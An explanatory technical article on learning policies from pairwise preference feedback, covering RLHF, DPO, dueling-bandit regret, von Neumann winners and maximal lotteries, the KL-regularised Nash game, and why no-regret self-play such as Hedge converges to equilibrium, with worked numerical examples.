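# Regret-based learning of policies from preference feedback

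## What does regret mean when the only feedback is a comparison?

Regret-based learning of policies from preference feedback is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on judgements of the form "this response is better than that one". Regret is how far a choice falls short of some better alternative. Depending on the method, it can be the quantity that training reduces, a measure of the result, a guess about what people are judging when they compare responses, or a rule for choosing when nobody knows exactly what people want. The best-known application is the last stage of training a language model, but the ideas came partly from work on search engines and partly from game theory and decision analysis, and each field defined regret differently.

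### Policies, comparisons and the usual way of training

A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible response. For a language model, π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers the user's prompt x with the response y. For a robot controller, x is the state of the world and y is an action. Preference training starts from a model that already works fairly well, usually one that its developers have tuned on examples of good answers. This model is the reference policy, π_ref, and most methods keep the new policy close to it.

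The feedback comes from a preference oracle, which may be a person, a trained model or an AI judge. The theory needs only the probability P(y beats y') that the oracle prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each query as a single flip of a coin with that bias. P(y beats y') and P(y' beats y) add up to one, and a response beats itself with probability one half. These conditions allow cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Papers that add no further assumption use the term "general preferences".

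The commonest further assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y), hidden from view, and that the chance of winning depends on the difference:

P(y beats y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under a Bradley–Terry oracle, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win a comparison. A reward lead of one unit gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three units gives 95%. The oracle's preferences cannot form cycles because numerical rewards put all the responses in a single order.

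The usual training route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), goes through that hidden reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it in stages. Developers sample pairs of answers from the reference policy and have people mark the better one. They then fit a reward model, choosing the r that makes the observed choices most probable under Bradley–Terry. Finally they adjust the policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

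average of r(x, y) − β KL(π || π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted on. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in the same paper, skips the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution:

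π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference policy gives two answers a half each and their rewards are 1 and 0, then β = 1 yields a 73/27 split, while β = 0.1 puts almost all the probability on the better answer. Computing Z(x) for a real model would mean summing over every possible text, which is out of the question. But the formula also runs backwards, giving r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and in the difference between two rewards the Z terms cancel. So the Bradley–Terry probability can be written with policies alone, and DPO trains π by maximising the probability of the recorded choices:

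loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ), averaged over the data,

with y⁺ the winner of the pair and y⁻ the loser. Neither the reward-model route nor DPO mentions regret. They are the background against which regret-based methods define themselves.

### Regret when payoffs are visible

Online learning is the study of learners that choose, see what happens, and choose again, with no assumption that the world is stable or even indifferent to them. In such a setting a raw score means little, because a low total may only show that every option was bad. The standard remedy is external regret: over T rounds, the total payoff of the best fixed choice in hindsight minus the payoff the learner received. If u_t(y) is the payoff of option y in round t and y_t is what the learner chose, then

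external regret = max over y of Σ u_t(y) − Σ u_t(y_t), with both sums running over t = 1, …, T.

Here is a learner with two options and five rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Payoff of B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Learner's choice | B | A | A | B | A | |
| Learner's payoff | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

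Always choosing A would have earned 4 and the learner earned 2, so the external regret is 2, or 0.4 per round. External regret compares the learner only with fixed choices, even though switching options at the right moments would have earned 5. A learner that earned 5 this way would have a regret of −1.

A no-regret algorithm is one whose external regret per round goes to zero whatever the payoffs are. The name is a little misleading, since total regret may keep growing. If it grows like the square root of the number of rounds, T, it is about 10 after 100 rounds and about 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A no-regret learner has to randomise. Otherwise, with two options, an opponent who can predict its choice could give that option 0 and the other 1 in every round. The learner would earn nothing, while one of the two fixed choices would earn at least T/2. The classic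 no-regret algorithm is Hedge, which shifts probability towards options with higher past payoffs. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) traces the concept from Leonard Savage's 1951 work on worst-case regret to James Hannan's 1957 work on repeated games. Some authors still call no-regret strategies "Hannan consistent".

### What takes the place of the payoff

This arithmetic is impossible when the feedback is a comparison, because the learner finds out that y beat y' but never sees u(y) or u(y'). More data does not solve the problem. Under Bradley–Terry, rewards of 2 and 1 produce the same choice probabilities as rewards of 102 and 101. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the preferences nor the best penalised policy. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, there may be no reward to recover.

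A comparison gives evidence about an answer's chance of winning, and that chance can serve as a payoff. If the opponent plays y'_t in round t, the payoff of answer y is u_t(y) = P(y beats y'_t). The definition of external regret then applies unchanged, but the payoff now depends on the opponent. An answer may win 90% of its comparisons against a careless draft and 40% against a polished one, and neither figure measures the quality of the answer itself. The learner also sees only a single random win or loss each round, not the probability of winning.

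This way of keeping score began with search engines. Clicks are a poor measure of how good a page of results is, since people click on whatever stands near the top, but an engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and see whose links attract the clicks. As Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, put it, nobody knows how to establish that a set of results is worth 5.6 to a user, whereas experiments can reliably establish that one set is worth more than another. In the same year Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, set out the version with a finite list of options. ("Bandit" is the field's word for a problem in which the learner sees the result only of what it tried, after the one-armed bandits of casinos.) In each round the learner picks two of K options, which may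 be the same one twice, and sees which wins. Its regret for the round is

[P(best beats a) − ½] + [P(best beats b) − ½],

where a and b are the options it picked and "best" is the option that beats all the others. Suppose the best option beats a 60% of the time and b 75% of the time. A duel between a and b then costs 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, and a duel of the best option with itself costs nothing. Yue and colleagues read the number as a share of dissatisfied users: those who would have preferred the best option to what they got.

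The learner never observes this regret, because a duel between a and b gives no direct evidence of how either would do against the best option, which the learner has yet to identify. Yue and colleagues also define a weak regret that counts only the smaller of the two terms, 0.10 in the example. The later survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) averages the two terms and uses "strong regret" for the larger one, so the same duel has a regret of 0.35, 0.175 or 0.25, depending on the definition.

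The formula looks unlike external regret but is closely related to it. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, where the von Neumann winner (a randomised policy that beats or ties every other) first appeared, dropped the assumption that a single best option exists and compared the learner with the best policy in hindsight. On a scale of probabilities their regret is

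max over π of Σ [P(π beats a_t) + P(π beats b_t) − 1].

The two picks can be treated as two players who together win exactly one point per duel, which is the 1 in the formula. If π replaced the first player, it would face b_t, and if it replaced the second, it would face a_t. The expression is the sum of the two players' external regrets, both measured against the same fixed π. Under the assumptions of Yue and colleagues, it matches their regret up to a constant factor.

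### Four quantities with one name

Most theory of self-play starts from external regret. A policy playing against a copy of itself wins half the time by symmetry, so its external regret after T rounds is the most rounds any fixed policy would have won against π_1, …, π_T, minus T/2. If the best fixed policy would have won 560 of 1,000 such rounds on average, the regret is 60.

Best-response regret allows a new rival in every round. Let

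J(π, π') = P(π beats π') − β KL(π || π_ref) + β KL(π' || π_ref)

be the score of π against π' when both pay the KL penalty. The duality gap of π is how far a best-responding opponent can push this score below one half:

gap(π) = ½ − min over π' of J(π, π'), and best-response regret = Σ gap(π_t).

The difference between best-response regret and external regret can be as large as possible. Suppose β is zero and three responses form a cycle, where A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. The learner plays A, B and C in rotation, each time against a copy of itself. Any fixed response would win one round in three, lose one and tie one, which gives it the same average score as the learner, so the external regret after 300 rounds is zero. But in every round some response would have been certain to beat the learner, so each gap is ½ and the best-response regret is 150.

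Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, list four regrets for games of this kind, according to whether the rival is fixed or new each round and whether one player counts or both. They prefer the one-player, new-rival version because developers deploy only one policy. Their remark that fixed and changing rivals correspond to "external" and "internal (swap)" regret is loose, because internal regret is external regret taken separately over the rounds in which the player chose a particular action, as *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) explains. Nan and colleagues use a different scale, defining the duality gap as the best score anyone can get against π minus the worst score π can get against anyone. Because J(π, π') = 1 − J(π', π), this is exactly twice the gap of Lee and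 colleagues.

Segment regret has nothing to do with rounds of learning. It is a property of a stretch of behaviour, and the people who give the feedback are the ones supposed to be sensitive to it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define it for a segment σ, a short run of states s_t and actions a_t, as

regret(σ) = Σ [V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)].

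V(s) is the total future reward from behaving optimally from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same total if the agent first takes action a. Each bracket, V(s) − Q(s, a), is the reward lost by taking that action instead of the best one. If the outcomes of actions are certain, the sum reduces to V(start) minus the reward collected on the way minus V(end). For example, a robot might lose one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps from it, for a regret of −5 + 2 + 3 = 0. In another it takes two steps away and ends seven steps from the goal, for a regret of −5 + 2 + 7 = 4. The usual model, in which people compare only the reward inside each clip, treats the two as equal because the robot loses 2 points in both. Knox and colleagues put the difference in regret into the logistic function instead, and their model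 predicts that a person would choose the first clip 98% of the time.

Minimax regret is a way of choosing a policy before the reward is fully known. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from the difficulty people have in putting exact numbers on what they want. Answers to simple questions, which can take the form of a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, narrow the rewards down to a set. Writing V_r(π) for the value of policy π if r is the true reward, they choose the π that minimises

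max over feasible r of [ max over π' of V_r(π') − V_r(π) ].

Suppose two reward functions remain possible. Policy A is worth 10 under one and 2 under the other, while policy B is worth 3 under both. At worst, A falls 1 short of the best available policy and B falls 7 short, so minimax regret selects A. Maximin, the more familiar cautious rule, compares only the policies' lowest values and selects B, giving up a possible gain of 7 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Whichever feasible reward function is the true one, no other policy is better than the minimax regret choice by more than the minimax regret, which is 1 in this example.

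That guarantee holds only for the policies that were available when it was computed. Adding a policy C worth 0 under the first reward and 20 under the second raises A's worst-case shortfall from 1 to 18, although nobody's preferences have changed. For this reason, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) avoids relying on such a bound. Its aim is to learn what each stakeholder values and to reuse the answer as the available transplant policies change, and a small regret over one set of policies does not show that the learner has learned those values correctly.

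A method called "regret-based" may use only one of the four kinds of regret, and a guarantee about one kind does not imply a guarantee about another. For example, a reward learner built on segment regret need not include an online learner or bound the regret of one, and vanishing external regret in a self-play algorithm implies nothing about how people compare its answers.

The same training run can have two regrets that behave differently. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies the standard method of fitting a Bradley–Terry reward and optimising it with a KL penalty, repeated as new comparisons come in. Earlier work measured regret as the total shortfall from the best penalised policy and proved a bound that grows with the logarithm of T. Kang counts only whether the fitted reward ranks the best response first, and proves that this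 total stays below a constant however long training runs, provided that the best response leads the rest by a definite margin. In the two-answer example above, with β = 1, the ideal policy splits 73/27. A fitted reward that produces a 60/40 split already ranks the better answer first, so it has no regret on Kang's measure but still has some on the older one.

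## What is the best policy when preferences run in a circle?

Yue and colleagues defined regret for duelling bandits by comparing each choice with an option that beats all the others, but such an option may not exist. Suppose the oracle prefers A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.7 and C to A with probability 0.6. Any policy that always gives the same answer will then lose to some other answer more often than not. Measuring regret in this case requires a different definition of the best policy.

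A cycle like this can arise even when each person ranks the answers consistently. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use the standard example, the Condorcet paradox, in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. One third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

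### Four kinds of winner

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats each of the others more than half the time. The 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 cycle has none. A Copeland winner is a response that wins the most head-to-head contests, and here all three tie with one win each. The Borda winner is the response with the highest chance of beating a rival drawn at random. Here it is A, with (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.60, against 0.45 for both B and C.

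A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities w over the responses. It has to win at least half the time against every response y':

Σ w(y) P(y beats y') ≥ ½, with the sum running over all responses y.

For this cycle, the von Neumann winner gives A with probability 1/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/2.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Probability in w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
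| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1/6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1/2 |
| The mixture w | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |

Weighting each column by w confirms the bottom row. Against A the mixture wins 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.5 of the time. Against B it wins 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.5, and against C it wins 1/3 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the winner's lead over one half in the contest between the other two. The leads are 0.2 for B against C, 0.1 for C against A and 0.3 for A against B, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3. C gets half the probability despite its low Borda score because it is the only response that beats A. With less of C in the mixture, an opponent could play A and win more than half the time.

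A von Neumann winner always exists, and the proof takes a few lines. Let M(y, y') = P(y beats y') − ½, and let two players choose probability distributions p and q over the responses. The first player receives the average of M, written M(p, q), and the second player loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because M(p, q) = −M(q, p). John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that in such a game it makes no difference which player commits first:

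max over p of min over q of M(p, q) = min over q of max over p of M(p, q) = v.

By symmetry, the middle expression equals −(max over q of min over p of M(q, p)), which is the left-hand expression with p and q exchanged and a minus sign in front. So v = −v, and v must be zero. Some p therefore has M(p, q) ≥ 0 against every q, which makes it a von Neumann winner. This argument is due to Dudík and colleagues, and it requires randomisation. The safest single response in the example is A, which wins only 40% of the time against C, while the mixture never wins less than 50% of the time. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner, since any mixture that includes other responses would lose to it.

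*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that linear programming finds the mixture exactly when the list of responses is short. For a language model, this would require a table with a row for every possible text, so training has to approach the mixture through repeated play.

The four definitions also differ in how they treat clones, which are copies of an existing option. Adding two copies of C to the example lowers A's Borda score to (0.8 + 3 × 0.4)/4 = 0.50 and raises B's to (0.2 + 3 × 0.7)/4 = 0.575, so B becomes the Borda winner although no preference has changed. Adding clones can also change the Copeland winner. The von Neumann winner still gives C half the probability, divided among the copies in any proportion. Clones are common in language-model data because a model sampled many times on one prompt tends to produce the same few answers in different words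 (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

### What happens to a cycle when a reward model is fitted to it

No reward function can reproduce the cycle, since it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if there are no ties and no cycles, some reward function gives the higher score to the winner of every contest. This is a weaker condition than Bradley–Terry, which also requires the difference in rewards to determine how often one option beats another. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C 69% of the time.

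Developers can still fit a Bradley–Terry reward to cyclic data, and it will rank the responses by their Borda scores, or average win rates. This is because each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one at the minimum of the loss, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted average. Halpern and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited data and a separate free reward for every response, and they trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's work. They add that many developers first reduce each pair's votes to a majority verdict, which changes the ranking to Copeland's.

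In the example, with all pairs sampled equally often, the fit gives B and C the same reward, and A's reward is higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. The fitted model therefore predicts that A beats each rival 60% of the time and that B and C tie. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the best penalised policy answers A 97% of the time, and an opponent who always answers C beats it about 60% of the time. No value of β produces the von Neumann winner, because the penalised policy always gives B and C equal probabilities, while the von Neumann winner gives C three times as much as B. DPO has the same optimum if the policy can represent any distribution.

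In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove the general point with another cycle, in which A beats B 70% of the time, B always beats C and C always beats A. The von Neumann winner chooses A, B and C with probabilities 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. Their proof takes the fitted rewards to be 0, 1 and 0, which is not quite right, since the Borda scores are 0.35, 0.65 and 0.50 and C's reward should be higher than A's. The conclusion still holds with this corrected, because the winner gives A and B equal probabilities and no policy fitted from a uniform reference does so at any finite β.

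If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the response with the highest reward beats every other response, so it is both the Condorcet winner and the von Neumann winner, and both approaches have the same target. But the approaches can disagree even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher Borda score, 0.70 against 0.55, and a fitted reward ranks B first.

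The targets can also differ under a perfect Bradley–Terry oracle when the policy's distribution is constrained. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2, and allows only policies that give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second. Mixing the first two responses earns the highest average reward, but always giving the third beats that mixture 50 times in 99. This happens because average reward keeps rising with the size of a response's lead, while its win rate cannot exceed 100%.

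A limited reward model can do even worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues showing that, when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, the fitted reward can rank y⁻ above y⁺ even though every annotator prefers y⁺. This can happen because one set of parameters must fit all comparisons at once. A learned preference model also shares parameters across comparisons, so moving to a game does not by itself rule out such errors.

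### An old answer from voting theory

Voting theorists had already proposed the same solution under the name "maximal lottery". Germain Kreweras introduced it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. The strongest argument for it is a theorem that Brandl and colleagues present in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), about two conditions that a fair rule might satisfy. Population-consistency means that if two groups of voters would each accept a lottery, they also accept it when they vote together. Composition-consistency means that choosing a cluster of similar options and then an option within it gives the same probabilities as choosing among all the options at once. No rule without lotteries meets both conditions, and the only probabilistic rule that does is the one that returns the maximal lotteries. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends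 the theorem from fractions of a population to finite numbers of voters.

The result partly settles an eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Maximal lotteries combine the defining strength of Borda's method, population-consistency, with that of Condorcet's, electing the Condorcet winner. Swamy and colleagues note that this is useful in practice for language models, because developers often merge preference data from different groups. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested the idea on a language model, using a simulated population whose preferences among three colours formed a cycle. After training, the model named each colour about a third of the time.

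### The game with a KL penalty

These theorems concern a game without a reference policy. Munos and colleagues penalise both players for moving away from π_ref, to keep the trained policy close to it as RLHF does. The score of π against π' is then J(π, π'), as defined earlier. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In this game, both players use the same policy at equilibrium, called the regularised Nash policy π*.

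The best reply to a fixed opponent has the same form as the exact solution in RLHF, with the win rate in place of the reward. At equilibrium the opponent is π* itself, so

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y beats π*)/β ) / Z(x).

Munos and colleagues prove that exactly one policy satisfies this. The policy is unique because, with the KL penalty, there is only one best reply to each opponent. In a zero-sum game, any two equilibrium policies are best replies to each other as well as to themselves, so they must be the same policy.

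There can be several von Neumann winners without the penalty, for example when two responses tie. The penalty makes the solution unique, but the solution then depends on β. In the running example with a uniform reference policy, the regularised Nash policy is about (0.36, 0.32, 0.32) for β = 1, (0.44, 0.20, 0.37) for β = 0.1 and (0.35, 0.16, 0.49) for β = 0.01. Only the last is close to (1/3, 1/6, 1/2). The same β keeps the policy closer to the reference in this game than in RLHF, because win rates span a narrower range than rewards. In the earlier two-answer example with β = 1, the regularised game gives a 56/44 split, while RLHF gives 73/27.

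The duality gap is how far the best opponent can push π's score below ½. It cannot be negative, because the opponent can always copy π and tie. If it is zero, no opponent can do better than a tie, so π is an equilibrium policy. Without a penalty, the policy that always answers A has a gap of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Swamy and colleagues would report 0.4 for the same policy, because they add both players' possible gains and score preferences from −1 to 1. With a penalty, the gap is at least β KL(π || π*), so a small gap guarantees that π is close to π*.

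### How often do preferences form cycles?

How much this matters in practice depends on how common cycles are, and there is little evidence on that. Dudík and colleagues sampled sets of search-ranking methods from a collection of 136 and simulated users' clicks. The share of sets with a Condorcet winner fell quickly as the sets grew. In over a million samples, the von Neumann winner usually consisted of one or three methods and never more than five. These results come from simulated users choosing between search-ranking methods, so they may not hold for other kinds of preferences.

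Liu and colleagues prove that if the proportions of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses are random, about 6% of populations have a cycle. They also prove that with at least three labellers and n responses, the chance of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows. This holds both for labellers who rank at random and for the Luce model, in which each response has a weight λ and labellers tend to rank heavier responses higher.

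The Luce result is weaker evidence against rewards than it looks. In that model, a random labeller ranks response i above response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley–Terry model with reward log λ. A reward function therefore describes the population's preferences, and the cycles come from sampling only a few labellers. If the responses stay fixed and have unequal weights, the cycles disappear as the number of labellers grows. The theorem is a good reason to distrust majority votes from small panels, but it does not show that people's collective preferences are cyclic.

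Advocates of the Nash target mostly cite older studies on whether real people's preferences run in a circle. Munos and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's 1969 work on individual choices and call the question longstanding, and Liu and colleagues cite a cycle that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported in 2001. Neither paper's main argument depends on a count of cycles in the comparisons that developers train on.

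Munos and colleagues published results for another purpose that allow a small check for cycles. They had a large language model judge fourteen text summarisers against one another. One summariser beat all thirteen others, so there was a Condorcet winner, but three of the others formed a cycle. A model averaged over training beat the reward-trained model 51.0% of the time, the reward-trained model beat a self-play model 51.1% of the time, and the self-play model beat the averaged one 51.2% of the time. These rates are only about one percentage point above 50%, so the cycle could easily be noise. Cycles between policies also don't prove that there are cycles between responses. Munos and colleagues give the example of three policies that draw a number at random from {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7} respectively, where the higher number wins. The first policy beats the second, the second beats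 the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9, although the numbers themselves don't form a cycle.

### Objections to the Nash target

When the population's preferences form a cycle, someone who asks the same question twice may get two different recommendations, and may not want that. The guarantee holds on average over many draws, but each user gets only one. Consistency matters most for questions such as medical advice, though a Condorcet winner seems more likely there. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and otherwise mixes at least three responses. A developer can still choose a fixed answer and calculate how much this lowers the worst-case win rate, which falls from 50% to 40% in the running example.

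The target also depends on which responses are available. Liu and colleagues construct a cycle of three responses and a fourth that beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. The equilibrium puts all its probability on the fourth response, but would be a mixture of the other three if the fourth were removed. Near-copies cause a milder version of this problem. Halpern and colleagues warn that a maximal lottery is robust to exact clones but not to approximate ones, however close. If a reworded C beats the original C 51% of the time and does equally well against A and B, all of C's probability, which was one half, moves to the new wording. This is harmless as long as both versions give the same advice.

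The von Neumann winner can also exclude the option that performs best on average. Dudík and colleagues give a table of five options in which the fourth is both the Copeland and the Borda winner, yet the von Neumann winner is an even mixture of the first three. This seems to be rare, since the von Neumann winner in their search data included at least one Copeland winner more than 99.9% of the time. Ideally, the equilibrium uses only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) warns that several preference models in practical use do not guarantee this.

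The most serious objection concerns minorities. Advocates often say the Nash target preserves diverse views. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three types of people each have one strict preference, and together their preferences form a cycle. If the types make up roughly 31%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium policy chooses the three answers 34%, 34% and 31% of the time, while a fitted reward leads to the same answer every time. A slight change in the population moves the equilibrium slightly but can switch the reward-based choice to a different answer.

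That smoothness depends on the cycle. Swamy and colleagues motivate their method with two options that each satisfy half the population, where a tiny error in the reward can leave one half with nothing. But the von Neumann winner is just as abrupt in that case, because it always gives the majority's option and so switches completely when the split moves from 51% to 49% to 49% to 51%. The KL penalty softens the jump, more so in the game than in RLHF. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the 51% option gets about 52% of the probability in the regularised game and 60% under a fitted reward. The protection for the minority then comes from the reference policy, which may or may not favour the minority's option.

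Comparisons also don't directly show how much people care. If 51% slightly prefer one answer and 49% would find it offensive, neither the Nash target nor a reward model fitted to the same votes reflects that difference in intensity. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues on how far this can lower average utility. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by a Bradley–Terry rule, where a number s sets how sharply choices respond to utility. The loss is measured by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average that the policy achieves. When s is large and each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a ratio below about s/2. The Nash target without a KL penalty achieves this bound, while the ratio for the reward-based choice can be about s or more.

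The Nash target makes the best possible use of single comparisons in the worst case, but it could still lose a factor of s/2, which is large. A different target cannot recover information that the feedback lacks. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the mix of preference types in the population. Developers could then choose an objective that protects minorities, which one comparison per person does not allow.

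## Why does low regret lead to an equilibrium?

A learner can approach the von Neumann winner by playing against itself, even if its algorithm makes no reference to equilibria. If the learner keeps its external regret low, the average of the policies it has used must be hard to beat. Given a low-regret algorithm, the proof takes a few lines.

### Hedge and its regret bound

Hedge starts from the uniform policy. After each round it multiplies the probability of every option by a factor that grows with the option's payoff:

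π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η u_t(y)) / Z_t,

where u_t(y) is a payoff between 0 and 1, η is the step size and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. The new policy is the one that maximises

η × (average of u_t(y) under π) − KL(π || π_t).

This is the RLHF objective with the previous policy in place of the reference policy, so it has the same kind of exact solution. Optimisation researchers call the update mirror descent. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) presents it as a generalisation of Littlestone and Warmuth's "weighted majority" algorithm.

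To bound the regret, let U_t(y) be the total payoff of option y over the first t rounds, and let W_t = Σ exp(η U_t(y)), summed over the K options. Then W_0 = K. The proof squeezes log W_T between two quantities. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so

log W_T ≥ η max over y of U_T(y).

For the other side, the ratio W_t / W_{t−1} equals the average of exp(η u_t(y)) under π_t. Write m_t for the learner's own average payoff in round t. Hoeffding's lemma says that the ratio is at most exp(η m_t + η²/8). The reason is that the logarithm of the ratio, as a function of η, starts at zero with slope m_t, and its second derivative is the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, which cannot exceed ¼. Multiplying the ratios for all T rounds gives

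log W_T ≤ log K + η Σ m_t + η² T/8.

Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by η,

external regret = max over y of U_T(y) − Σ m_t ≤ (log K)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large when the steps are too small to find the good options quickly, and the second is large when the learner overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 log K / T), which makes the terms equal and gives

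external regret ≤ √(T log K / 2).

The proof assumes nothing about where the payoffs come from, so the bound holds even if an opponent sees π_t before choosing them. The bound also grows very slowly with the number of options, and is only 3.7 times as large for three million options as for three. Freund and Schapire's own bound from 1996, √(2 log K / T) + (log K)/T per round, is about twice as large.

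### From two learners to one

Now let two learners play each other. In round t the first uses policy p_t and the second uses q_t. The first receives P(p_t beats q_t) and the second receives the rest, 1 − P(p_t beats q_t). Their regrets are

R₁ = max over y of Σ P(y beats q_t) − Σ P(p_t beats q_t),

R₂ = Σ P(p_t beats q_t) − min over y' of Σ P(p_t beats y').

The sum of P(p_t beats q_t) appears once with each sign, so it cancels when the two lines are added. A response's average win rate against q_1, …, q_T is also its win rate against their average, q̄. The same holds for p̄, and therefore

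max over y of P(y beats q̄) − min over y' of P(p̄ beats y') = (R₁ + R₂)/T.

The first term on the left is the most that any policy can win against q̄, and the second is the least that p̄ can win against any policy. If both learners have vanishing regret, the difference goes to zero, so neither player can gain much by switching from (p̄, q̄) to another policy alone. The average policies therefore approach a Nash equilibrium.

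The same argument proves the minimax theorem, which is used to show that a von Neumann winner exists. Freund and Schapire proved the theorem with a single learner. In every round, the opponent picks the best reply to the learner's current policy, so the opponent never has positive regret. The method has since become teaching material, and *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster* (Koehler, 2026) uses it to give a short proof of the theorem.

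Comparing responses creates a symmetric game, so a second learner is unnecessary. If two copies of an algorithm start from the same policy, they receive the same payoffs and make the same updates, so they stay identical. Swamy and colleagues use this observation to show that any no-regret algorithm finds a von Neumann winner by playing against itself. They call the method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). In practice, developers need to store and train only one model, and they avoid adversarial training, which is known to be unstable.

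The one-player result also has a direct proof. The learner's total payoff against copies of itself is T/2, while the best fixed response would have earned T times its win rate against the average policy π̄. Hence

external regret / T = max over y of P(y beats π̄) − ½.

Because the two sides are equal, measuring one gives the other. For example, a regret of 60 after 1,000 rounds means that no opponent beats the average policy more than 56% of the time. The equality also explains why the learner that rotated through a cycle of A, B and C had no external regret. Its average policy, which puts one third on each, is the von Neumann winner of that cycle.

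With three responses and 1,000 rounds, Hedge's bound makes the right-hand side at most 0.023. No opponent can then beat the average policy more than about 52.3% of the time, whatever the preferences are.

Here are the first two steps on the running example, with a step size of 1. A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.7, and C beats A with probability 0.6.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
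| First policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Win rate against it | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| Second policy | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Win rate against it | 0.564 | 0.458 | 0.471 |
| Third policy | 0.379 | 0.308 | 0.313 |

After two rounds, the learner has earned 1 and always answering A would have earned 1.131, so the regret is 0.131, or 0.066 per round. A beats the average of the first two policies 56.6% of the time, as the equality requires.

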